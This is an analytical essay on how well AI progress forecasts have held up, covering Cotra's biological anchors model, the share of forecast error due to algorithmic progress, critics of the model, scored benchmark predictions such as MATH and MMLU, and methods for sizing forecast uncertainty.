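However, Cotra may have underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy and overestimated spending, so that the two errors cancelled out. In 2022 she raised her estimate of what a dollar would buy in 2025 more than ninefold, to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives three reasons: a newer chip was two to three times as powerful as the one Cotra had used, large companies paid a third to a half of the public rental price, and utilisation had risen from a third to about half. Cotra also became less confident that anyone would spend $1 billion on a training run by 2025. At her revised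 price, Grok 4's compute would have cost only about $130 million.

Cotra's forecast still looks good beside those of superforecasters, people who have been unusually accurate in past forecasting contests. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median forecast for the largest spending on a single AI experiment by the end of 2024 was $35 million. Hadshar notes that Epoch AI's estimates had already shown this to be too low in 2023. The superforecasters also expected the price of computing to halve only every 4.1 years, partly because the question did not count gains such as lower precision. Putting their answers into Cotra's model moves its median to about 2090.

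Their forecast of algorithmic progress was closer than Cotra's. They expected the compute needed for image recognition to halve every 1.6 years, while Cotra had assumed that the compute needed for transformative AI would halve every 2 to 3.5 years.

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that extends Cotra's. In his model, AI speeds up research as it learns to do more of the work, which moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox compared the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements, and Alexander used the comparison in his 2026 Astral Codex Ten review of Cotra's forecast.

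Alexander concluded that Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing, ignored the growing length of training runs, and were badly wrong about algorithms. Whether they ignored run length depends on what counts as spending. If it means money spent on chips and data centres, longer runs are an additional source of compute. But Cotra forecast the cost of the compute used in a run, which rises with the run's length, so her figure could already include longer runs.

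Alexander's verdict on spending may also be too generous in the long run. Cotra expected rapid growth until 2025 and then a doubling only every two years or so. Since 2020 the cost of the leading training runs has doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI expects data centres to take longer to build as they get bigger, but thinks companies could still increase training compute 5-fold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their chips. If they do, Cotra's spending figures will soon be far too low.

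### How much of the shortfall came from algorithms

According to Alexander, the forecasters expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They expected algorithms to improve about 1.3-fold a year, while Epoch AI measured a 3.0-fold improvement. Dividing growth in effective compute by improvement in algorithms gives the growth in training compute, which was about 2.8-fold a year in the forecast and about 3.6-fold in practice.

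| | Forecast growth per year | Measured growth per year | Shortfall | Share of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold | 1.3-fold | 23% |
| Algorithms | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold | 2.3-fold | 77% |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold | 3.0-fold | 100% |

The last column uses logarithms, so for algorithms it is

log(3.0 ÷ 1.3) ÷ log(10.7 ÷ 3.6) = 0.363 ÷ 0.473 ≈ 77%

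Crox's own totals differ, at about 2.5-fold a year for Davidson's original model and about 12-fold for Epoch AI's measurements. With these totals and the same rates for algorithms, the share of the shortfall due to algorithms drops to 53%, and training compute accounts for nearly half. Alexander's review also gives 3.6 as both the forecast growth of effective compute and the measured growth of training compute, which could be a coincidence or a mistake.

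With Cotra's original inputs, by contrast, algorithms account for about 95% of her shortfall from 2020 to 2025, because her forecast for training compute was close. She expected a run of 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, which implied growth of 4.2-fold a year from GPT-3 in 2020. Actual growth from GPT-3 to Grok 4 was 4.4-fold a year. Algorithms make up a smaller share of the shortfall in Davidson's model because it assumed much slower growth in compute.

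Whichever comparison is right, algorithms accounted for at least half of the forecast error. If a forecast underestimates annual growth by a factor of 2.3, it will be too low by a factor of 65 after five years.

Alexander also writes that Davidson's model gives a date of 2030 once Crox puts in Epoch AI's growth rates, but those rates alone moved Crox's result only from 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also cut the compute needed for full automation from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP, because he judged that the AI of 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. This second change is a judgment about how close AI is to full automation, and nobody can check it against data as they can a price or a budget.

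### Why Cotra's rate for algorithms was so low

Cotra wrote that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main input. When she shared the report in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that many of its numbers were not settled.

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, which found a halving time of 16 months. She also had a colleague's summary of Katja Grace's 2013 study, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months in other areas of computing. Cotra chose a slower rate than Hernandez and Brown's because researchers had been able to work directly on image recognition, whereas nobody could test improvements on a transformative AI that did not exist. She also reasoned that such an AI might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

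The 10³³ anchor shows what each part of the error cost. The table changes only the rate for algorithms and keeps Cotra's other inputs.

| Rate for algorithms | Compute needed halves every | Year in which 10³³ FLOP becomes affordable |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 3 years | 2041 |
| Hernandez and Brown's | 16 months | 2036 |
| Epoch AI's | 7.6 months | 2030 |

About half of the 11-year difference comes from Cotra's decision to slow the rate down, and the other half from the study. Alexander attributes the study's half to its choice of target, which was matching AlexNet. That was an easy task by 2019, and Erdil and Besiroglu found that measured progress is much faster on harder tasks. Cotra had sensible reasons for slowing the rate, but she adjusted it in the wrong direction. She did say that some readers would want to raise it instead.

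The effect of the rate of algorithmic progress was easy to miss. When Alexander tried out Cotra's spreadsheet in 2022, he used Hernandez and Brown's faster rate, but he also made the price of computing fall more slowly, cut the maximum budget, lowered economic growth and changed the weights on the anchors. The median forecast moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes "don't really do much". The faster algorithms had offset part of the delay from the other changes, which would have been clear if he had changed one input at a time.

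### Whether 3-fold a year is the right comparison

The measured rate of algorithmic progress comes from the regressions on published language models, so the objections to those regressions apply here too. Using a different estimate would change how much of the shortfall is attributed to algorithms. The table uses Alexander's figures for training compute throughout.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Gain per year | Algorithms' share of the shortfall |
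|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, with Whitfill's correction | 1.2-fold | None: Cotra's rate was slightly too high |
| Small-model experiment of September 2026 | 1.6-fold | 45% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 65% |
| Ho and colleagues | 3-fold | 77% |
| Anson Ho's 2026 judgment | 10-fold | 89% |

These estimates measure different things. The September experiment used very small models, and only Anson Ho's figure fully includes post-training. Cotra needed a rate for the largest models on the broadest tasks, so the estimates towards the bottom of the table are more relevant, though the highest of them depends most on judgment.

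If one of the lowest rates is right, Cotra's growth rates were nearly correct and effective compute did not grow much faster than she expected. The speed of AI progress since 2020 would then need another explanation. Perhaps advanced abilities require less compute than most of her anchors suggest, or the gains from reasoning and tools, which these low estimates leave out, were large enough to make up the difference. In either case, the model's mistake would not be the one Alexander identified.

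### Three critics of the model

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the risks of AI, rejected the whole approach in 2021 because he did not believe that anyone could work out how much compute an AI would need from the brain's computing power or the history of evolution. Alexander illustrated the objection with a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and predicts spaceships as soon as people can build a ship as big as the Moon. Yudkowsky also argued that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, somebody would discover a better one first, and that Cotra's steady rate of algorithmic progress could not capture such a discovery.

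Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late. Alexander thinks he was right for the wrong reason, because deep learning improved faster than Cotra expected and no new approach has replaced it. Reasoning models make this less clear. They let developers improve AI without a proportional increase in training compute, although Bengio and colleagues report that more compute for a model's initial training still helps. Reasoning models therefore fall between the gradual improvement in Cotra's model and the replacement of deep learning that Yudkowsky seemed to have in mind. Yudkowsky's forecast was also easier to get right than Cotra's because he gave few numbers, and the closest he came to a date was a half-serious offer of even odds on 2030.

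The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist thought the model was mainly an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, almost any amount becomes affordable, including enough to repeat evolution. This is a fair description of the longer forecasts. In the 10³³ example, cheaper computing accounts for more than half of the fall in cost by 2041, on a logarithmic scale. But it accounts for only about a fifth of the growth in training compute since 2020, and increased spending accounts for nearly all the rest, so Moore's law has mattered less so far than nostalgebraist expected.

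In a side remark that has held up better, nostalgebraist pointed out that the model also included a forecast for algorithms, and that readers who doubted this forecast should trust the dates even less. The forecast rested mainly on one study of image recognition. Alexander admits that algorithms turned out to be "where all the action was", if the 3-fold estimate is right.

Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had two more years of data than Cotra when he argued in 2022 that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also thought her model was overconfident, because it gave a wide range for the compute needed but treated the halving times for prices and algorithms as "static singular values rather than distributions".

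Of the three criticisms, this one has held up best, and it applies whichever estimate of algorithmic progress is correct. Cotra's forecast is less cautious than it looks from the wide range of its anchors, which run from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP. In the 10³³ example, raising the yearly gain from algorithms from about 1.3-fold to 3-fold moves the date as much as cutting the compute needed 10,000-fold. A range that included both rates would have given much more probability to dates around 2030, even if Cotra had kept 1.3-fold as her best guess.

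## Scored predictions and the causes of their errors

Cotra's date for transformative AI is still in the future, but forecasters have also made hundreds of short-range predictions about AI, and the dates for many of these have passed. Their errors are easy to measure but harder to explain, because a forecast can miss for reasons other than leaving out a cause or misjudging its size. Developers may have aimed for a particular test, or the forecaster may have been too confident.

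### A forecast about competition mathematics

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced a test for AI made of 12,500 problems from school mathematics contests. The best model solved 6.9% of them. Larger models did only slightly better than small ones, so the researchers thought that relying on scale alone would be impractical and that progress would probably need new algorithms.

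In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose group at UC Berkeley had helped create MATH, paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform for professional forecasters. Between 60 and 70 people predicted the best published MATH score as of June 30 in each of the next four years. Their combined forecast was 12.7% for 2022, 21% for 2023, 31% for 2024 and 52% for 2025. Steinhardt had expected slower progress.

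Google's Minerva model, published on June 30, 2022, the day the first forecast came due, scored 50.3%. The forecasters had thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper recalled in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2023. Small prizes may have discouraged careful work, since the average payout for the whole MATH contest was only about $80 per person. But Steinhardt also paid a team of experienced forecasters about $2,500 for a separate forecast, and they gave only about a 25% chance that any model would pass 50.3% by 2026.

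If Google had released its result a day later, the best published score would still have been 6.9%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The errors for later years depend much less on a single release date. Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, closed in January 2025 with an answer of 94.8%, so the forecast of 52% for June 2025 was also far too low.

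### Where Minerva's gain came from

Google built Minerva by training PaLM further on web pages and scientific papers full of mathematics. Earlier collections of web text had often lost the formulas, but Google's researchers took care to keep them. They then applied majority voting to 64 solutions per problem. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) gives the score at each stage.

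| System | Score on MATH | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| Best published result before Minerva | 6.9% | |
| PaLM, with 540 billion parameters | 8.8% | 1.9 |
| PaLM after extra training on mathematics | 33.6% | 24.8 |
| The same model with majority voting | 50.3% | 16.7 |

Counted in this order, mathematical text supplied 57% of the gain, voting 38% and scale only 4%. But scale helped much more after a model had trained on mathematical text. Going from 8 billion parameters to 540 billion added 7.3 points without that text and 19.5 points with it. Averaging over the two orders, as in the Shapley calculation, attributes 13 points to scale and 19 to the text. This average may still understate the effect of scale, because the large model trained on 26 billion tokens of the new mixture and the small one on 164 billion.

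Google's prompt for MATH contained four worked solutions, so the models wrote out their steps at every stage in the table, and the scores don't show how much this chain-of-thought prompting helped. It evidently did little for PaLM on these problems before the extra training, although it had tripled PaLM's score on easier ones. It could still have been essential after that training, since few contest problems can be solved in one step.

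### What the forecasters could have considered

The Hypermind forecasters published little of their reasoning, but the public record in August 2021 shows which causes they could have known about.

Scale was the obvious cause, and Hendrycks and colleagues had already found that scores rose only slowly with it. They had also released a large collection of mathematical training material with the test, and it had raised scores a little. Mathematical text was therefore a known cause, but nearly everyone underestimated its effect. Working in steps was also a known idea, since the contest's rules let models use scratch space, though the best-known paper on chain-of-thought prompting came out five months later. Majority voting, which Google researchers published in March 2022, is the most likely omission.

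To test whether an omission caused a miss, one can remove the omitted cause and check whether the forecast would still have failed. Without voting, Minerva would have scored 33.6%, which is more than two and a half times the forecast for 2022 and higher than the forecast for 2024. So the error did not depend on voting, the one cause that forecasters could hardly have named. OpenAI's davinci-002, a general model with neither Google's new text nor voting, scored 19.1% when Lewkowycz and colleagues tested it. Ordinary progress had therefore already passed the 2022 forecast, although nobody had published a score that showed it.

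The forecasters were also too confident. Researchers had tried only a few models on MATH by the summer of 2021, and scores on a new test can jump once people start working on it. On LAMBADA, an earlier language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who knew this could have given a large jump a reasonable probability without knowing which method would cause it.

Part of the jump came from training aimed specifically at mathematics. This extra training added 24.8 points on MATH but only 5.2 on the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. Google's researchers found little sign that the model had memorised answers. When they changed the wording or the numbers in 20 problems it had solved, it did about as well as before. But the MATH score, taken as a measure of AI in general, would have overstated progress.

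### A miss that an unforeseen discovery does explain

Steinhardt's contest also covered MMLU as a whole. The forecast for June 2022 was 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%, again outside the forecasters' 90% range.

Two DeepMind models beat the forecast. Gopher scored 60.0% in December 2021, and Chinchilla scored 67.5% three months later with about the same training compute. The main difference was that Chinchilla was smaller and trained on more text, which corrected the mistake in Kaplan's rule. About 7.5 points of the 10.4-point miss therefore came from a correction that no one had published when the forecasters made their predictions.

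The other two forecasts in the contest were more accurate. On a test of recognising actions in video, forecasters expected 73.0% and the best model scored 75.3%. They were too optimistic about a test that uses images altered to fool the model, expecting 70.4% when the result was 66.6%.

### A forecast that gave each cause a size

Two weeks after Minerva appeared, Steinhardt (2022), in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, predicted the next year's scores himself. He listed possible sources of improvement on MATH and guessed how many points each would add if it happened. A year later, Steinhardt (2023), in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, compared the list with what he thought had raised the score.

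| Source of improvement | Points expected in 2022 | Points credited in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing among answers better than by majority vote | 8, perhaps up to 25 | 0 |
| More training on mathematics | about 5 | −1 |
| Better chain-of-thought methods | 3 to 5, perhaps up to 10 | 8 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 4 | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More pretraining data | not listed | 2 |

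His median forecast was 73%, and OpenAI reached 69.6% with a version of GPT-4. The forecast was close partly because his errors cancelled out. He overestimated the gain from mathematical training and underestimated the gain from size, and he forgot that larger models usually train on more text too. OpenAI did find a better way to choose among answers, worth about 10 points, but it had used training data that the rules excluded. The points credited to each cause are guesses, because OpenAI published very little about how it trained GPT-4.

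The cause he left out was worth only two points. His list suggests that an expert can name, a year ahead, most of what will matter but still be unsure which items will happen or how large they will be.

Forecasters sometimes miss because they haven't looked closely at what already exists. In July 2022, the Hypermind forecast for MMLU in 2023 was 72.5%. Steinhardt calculated at the time that a model with Minerva's skill in science and Chinchilla's in other subjects would score 74.2%. His own median forecast was 82%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

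### Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the 2022 contest in which superforecasters underestimated spending on AI, had 169 participants. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%. Across this question and three language benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%.

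The four failures are not independent, because better language models improved the results on all of them. The Olympiad looks like the best example of a cause the forecasts left out, because the winning systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were reasoning models, and the first public models of that kind appeared two years after the tournament. But even if the forecasters could not have foreseen those models, they could have known about another approach that nearly succeeded earlier. In July 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 finished one point short of gold, mainly by using reinforcement learning to find proofs that a computer could check. OpenAI had published a similar method for Olympiad problems in early 2022.

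They also considered training budgets but badly underestimated them. Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost $100 million to $180 million. The experts had started with a much higher figure and lowered it after discussion. Anyone who expects budgets to stay that small has a reason to expect slow progress in mathematics, whatever they think about methods.

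The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so doubts about technology in general don't explain their low forecasts for AI. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes in 2024. Superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and climate experts 600,000.

Over all 38 resolved questions, the typical participant did no better than a formula that extended the current trend. Brundage similarly reported in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) that his own predictions were most accurate where he could extend a series of numbers, and less accurate where he relied on a few optimistic experts or on a feeling that a field was "hot". Extending a trend doesn't help with a new test like MATH, which had hardly any past scores.

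### Mixed errors in the longer records

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI from Metaculus, with deadlines from six months to more than six years away. By June 2023, 69 had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress, but only because errors in different categories cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

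Some of the biggest errors in the computing forecasts came from outside AI research. Graphics cards became much more expensive, probably because of pandemic shortages and demand from cryptocurrency miners. The forecasts also left out this cause, but it slowed progress. Other forecasting questions were poor measures of AI, such as those about the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations.

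On average, the forecasts gave the actual answer about 1.6 times as much probability as someone who treated every value in the allowed range as equally likely. For all numerical questions on Metaculus, the ratio was about 4.5, although those questions usually closed nearer to their deadlines. Metaculus's own review of 152 AI questions, *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, was more positive and found that the site's forecasts clearly beat simple baselines.

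The 2016 survey of researchers by AI Impacts included 32 milestones, and Levermore (2023) scored the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability p of each event and its outcome o:

Brier score = (1 ÷ n) · Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, and Brundage scored 0.22 on his 2017 forecasts. The researchers' answers implied that nine milestones would happen by March 2023, and Levermore counted ten that had. Moving all the researchers' dates later or earlier by a factor of 1.5 made their score worse.

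Here too, the forecasts were good overall but erred in both directions. Cotra and Piper found that language and programming had advanced faster than the researchers expected, while games and robotics had advanced more slowly. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that a robot could fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing store employee by about the start of 2022, but no robot could. The median dates were 2051 for matching the best students in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest, and 2066 for routinely proving theorems worthy of top journals. Both dates look much too late given the proofs that AI systems produced in 2026, though the second milestone also requires the AI to choose its own theorems.

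Data may explain much of the difference in progress between language and robotics. Developers could train language models on text already on the web, but they had no comparable record of how hands handle cloth. A forecaster who counted data as a cause but assumed the same rate of progress in every field would still have been too pessimistic about language and too optimistic about robots doing laundry.

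Some apparent errors come from the wording of the questions. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year by which a milestone had a 50% chance of being reached, and the other half for the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 50 years. One milestone was writing a high-school history essay that would earn a high grade. The first group's answers put the 50% point at 2023, which was almost exactly right, and the second group's put it at 2036. Researchers who answered a new version of the survey in mid-2022 still expected this milestone to take years, and ChatGPT came out a few months later.

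### Forecasts for 2025

By late 2024, forecasters had several years of surprises to learn from. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, asked its readers to predict AI progress in 2025, and 421 people replied. Along with each prediction, they could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Epoch AI reviewed their answers in early 2026.

| Question | Level when asked | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained it |
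|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 72% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
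| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

The benchmark forecasts were far better than those of 2021, and their ranges were about the right width. But the respondents were an unusual group. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so their accuracy doesn't show that most experts had become as accurate. Respondents who expected this before 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

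SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real problems in Python software. Respondents who predicted scores near 90% named real causes but gave them too much weight. They argued that reasoning models suited the task, that companies were training specifically for this test, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they pass the middle of the scale. Epoch AI agreed with all three arguments and found it puzzling that the score stopped at 81%. Faulty questions probably made up only 5 to 10% of the test, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

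*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in April 2025, had the same problem. It predicted that the best score on this test would reach 85% by the middle of the year. The actual figure was 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. Many people knew that companies were trying to improve their scores on this test, but they made their forecasts worse by expecting quick results.

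On Cybench, a hacking test, some respondents guessed low because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores. They misjudged what companies would publish, which doesn't show whether they understood what was making models better.

The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect partly because of timing. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, by the survey's organisers, reports that the survey ran from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025, and that OpenAI announced its o3 model partway through, raising the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. These errors nearly cancelled out when the forecasts were combined.

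Revenue was the worst miss. Even Cotra, who finished third of the 421, predicted only about $17 billion. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an old number for OpenAI, while Epoch AI puts the true level at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent in effect predicted 3.4-fold growth, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the old starting figure accounts for nearly half of the error and the underestimated growth for the rest, and neither has to come from a cause that forecasters left out.

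### Forecasts for 2026

Cotra's new forecast for METR's time horizon, made in January 2026, already looked clearly too low by early March. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. After AI systems proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided that this forecast had failed too, but she found the case more ambiguous when she checked (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*).

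She scored these forecasts five months before their deadline. Scoring early makes forecasters look more cautious than they were, because a prediction that AI will not do something by December can fail in July, while a prediction that it will cannot fail until the year is over. The same bias affects impressions of AI forecasting in general, because people notice a surprising success when it happens but may not notice when the predicted date for a laundry-folding robot passes without one.

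## How wide the error bars on current forecasts should be

A forecast of AI progress can use the wrong value for an input or leave out an input that matters. Cotra's model probably had both problems, with too low a rate of algorithmic progress and no term for the extra computation that reasoning models use on each answer. Forecasters can account for uncertainty in an input by trying a range of values, but a missing input is harder to account for because the model has no value to vary.

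### Uncertainty about the inputs

Forecasts like Cotra's divide a distance by a speed. The distance is the gap between the effective compute of today's systems and the amount that some ability requires. If the gap is G orders of magnitude, training compute grows c-fold a year and algorithms improve a-fold a year, then

years = G ÷ (log c + log a)

with logarithms in base 10. A gap of 12 orders of magnitude, about the span of Cotra's model, takes 22 years at the 3.6-fold yearly growth that Alexander attributed to the forecasters. At the 10.7-fold growth that he thought had really occurred, it takes 12.

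Suppose six orders of magnitude remain and training compute keeps growing 5-fold a year, as it has since 2020. The table uses Anson Ho's best guess for yearly software progress and the two ends of his 80% range.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10-fold | 6.0 |
| 10-fold | 50-fold | 3.5 |
| 50-fold | 250-fold | 2.5 |

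Rates of 2 and 50 are equally far from 10 on a logarithmic scale, but a rate of 2 delays the date by two and a half years, while a rate of 50 brings it forward by only one. This happens because dividing by an uncertain rate stretches the late side of the range more than the early side. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, told a reader that the late tail should also be long because compute and the number of human researchers are likely to grow more slowly over time.

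The size of the gap is uncertain too. Suppose its 80% range runs from four to eight orders of magnitude. Pairing the small gap with the fast rate and the large gap with the slow rate gives 1.7 to 8 years, which is too wide for an 80% range. The gap and the rate each have a 10% chance of falling beyond either end of their ranges, so if their errors are independent, each pairing has only a 1% chance that both values are more extreme. If the gap and the logarithm of the rate have bell-shaped distributions, the 80% range is 2.1 to 6.4 years, only a little wider than the range for algorithms alone.

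Some models account for this kind of uncertainty. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, optionally lets users enter several possible relations between compute and the share of tasks that AI can do, each with its own probability. Treating the rate of algorithmic progress the same way would have helped Cotra's forecast, but it would not have added reasoning models, which the forecast left out.

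### When algorithmic gains depend on compute

The formula also assumes that compute and algorithms improve separately, but many of the largest algorithmic gains have grown with the amount of compute, as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did. Forethought estimated the size of this effect from the results of Gundlach and colleagues. With compute growing as it actually did, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, or 3.5-fold a year. With compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, it would have risen only 155-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

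Multiplying the two growth rates causes little error as long as compute grows at its past rate, because the measured 3.5-fold already includes the algorithmic gains that came from larger training runs. The error becomes larger when growth in compute changes. Suppose a shortage of money or electricity froze training compute at its present level. A forecaster who still assumed that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year would expect them to close a gap of six orders of magnitude in 11 years. At 1.9-fold a year, it would take 22.

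Forecasters who overestimate compute will tend to overestimate algorithms too. Because these errors cancel less often than independent errors would, a range that treats them as independent is too narrow.

Forethought points out that scale dependence could also make progress faster than past rates suggest. If each new level of compute makes different improvements worthwhile, some future level may offer far more of them than earlier levels did. The fixed-budget figure is also uncertain because it depends on curves that Gundlach and colleagues extended well beyond their experiments. A different fixed budget would also give a different rate.

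### How far forecasts for other technologies strayed

Uncertainty about missing causes is hard to calculate, but one can measure how far missing causes have thrown off past forecasts. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and milk. They used hindcasts, in which they picked a past year, forecast later costs using only data up to that year, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

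The forecasting method assumes that the logarithm of the cost will keep changing at its past average yearly rate. Each year also adds a random shock of typical size K, and the shocks never wear off. If a shock lowers a technology's cost below the old trend line, the cost stays below it until shocks in the other direction cancel the gain.

If the record contains m yearly changes and the forecast looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of K², is

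Ξ = (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets comes from the shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m comes from having misjudged the trend itself, an error that compounds every year and shrinks as the record gets longer. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate K from the same record. Taking the square root gives the typical error, here as a multiple of one year's shock:

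| Length of record | 2 years ahead | 5 years ahead | 10 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.7 |
| 14 years | 1.6 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| 33 years | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 |

In about 6,400 hindcasts of up to 20 years, the errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large. Shocks tended to persist, so that one year of unusually fast progress often led to another. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this with a parameter θ, which replaces the brackets in the formula with A* ÷ (1 + θ²), where

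A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

A value of 0.63 for θ matched the errors well, but the average value within the individual cost records was only about 0.25. A forecaster who judged each technology by the fluctuations in its own record would have drawn ranges that were too narrow.

Solar panels show the size of the result. In 2013 they cost $0.82 per watt, and 33 yearly changes gave an average fall of about 10% a year with a K of 0.15. For 2030, 17 years ahead, τ + τ²/m is 25.8 and A* is 66.2, so the typical error in the logarithm of the price is

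0.15 × √(66.2 ÷ 1.397) ≈ 1.03

With a record this long, the fraction in front is close to one, and Farmer and Lafond left it out. The central forecast for solar panels in 2030 is $0.15 per watt, and two typical errors either way give a 95% range of $0.02 to $1.18. The forecast also implies a 5% chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. The range is this wide even though solar panels had a third of a century of fairly steady progress behind them.

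Among the 53 technologies, those whose costs fell faster also varied more from year to year, with K roughly equal to 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly fall in the logarithm of the cost. If AI algorithms improve 3-fold a year and follow the same line, a typical yearly shock would equal about 78% of a normal year's progress. A five-year forecast based on the 14 years since AlexNet would then typically be off by 2.2 years of progress, or 2.9 years if shocks persist. The comparison is loose because most of the technologies are chemicals, and the fastest-improving one, DNA sequencing, improved by less than 2.4-fold a year.

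### Whether absent causes call for wider ranges

The history of AI forecasts supports wider error bars. Before 2020, influential forecasters left out human feedback, and quantitative models had no term for computation at the time of use. Today's forecasting models list the causes known in 2026, and that list is probably incomplete too. Forecasters should therefore treat the range they get from varying only the listed inputs as a minimum.

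However, one could argue that a long trend already reflects inventions that nobody foresaw. AI progress between 2012 and 2026 included the transformer, RLHF and reasoning models, so a forecaster who extends the whole trend implicitly assumes that more such inventions will come. Adding an extra allowance for surprises would count them twice. Farmer and Lafond's results support this argument. Several of the technologies they studied changed trend abruptly, and their general formula still gave about the right range of errors, even though they neither modelled nor removed those changes.

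Whether a forecast already accounts for past surprises depends first on what the forecaster extends. A trend in results, such as benchmark scores, includes the effect of every cause, named or not, while a model that adds up separate inputs includes only what its builder measured. Hernandez and Brown measured their rate for image recognition on a fixed set of training photographs, so it excludes gains from using different ones. The regressions on text prediction miss most of the value of RLHF. Forecasters who build a model from such rates cannot say that it already includes past surprises.

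The record also has to contain enough surprises to give a reliable average. Suppose large inventions arrive at random, on average once every seven years. A 14-year record would contain two on average, but it has a 14% chance of containing none and a 14% chance of containing four or more. There is about an even chance that the next five years will bring none. If progress came instead from an average of five small inventions a year, the 14-year total would rarely be more than a quarter above or below its average of 70. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the gain from language algorithms to the transformer in their experiments, which suggests that AI progress is closer to the case of a few large inventions.

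Many current forecasts extend an even shorter record. The faster trend since the first reasoning models, for example, contains only about two yearly changes. Farmer and Lafond's formula needs more than three to give any answer. Monthly data would provide more points, but they would all reflect the same few inventions.

Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts may also make trends look a little too dependable. They began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They judged improvement over the full record, which a forecaster partway through could not have seen. They were therefore more likely to drop a technology that improved for a decade and then stopped improving, along with the bad forecasts that people would have made for it.

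Fourteen years of benchmark scores can support a forecast of next year's scores much better than a forecast of when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. The second forecast requires someone to decide what score such a system would get, and past data can't settle that.

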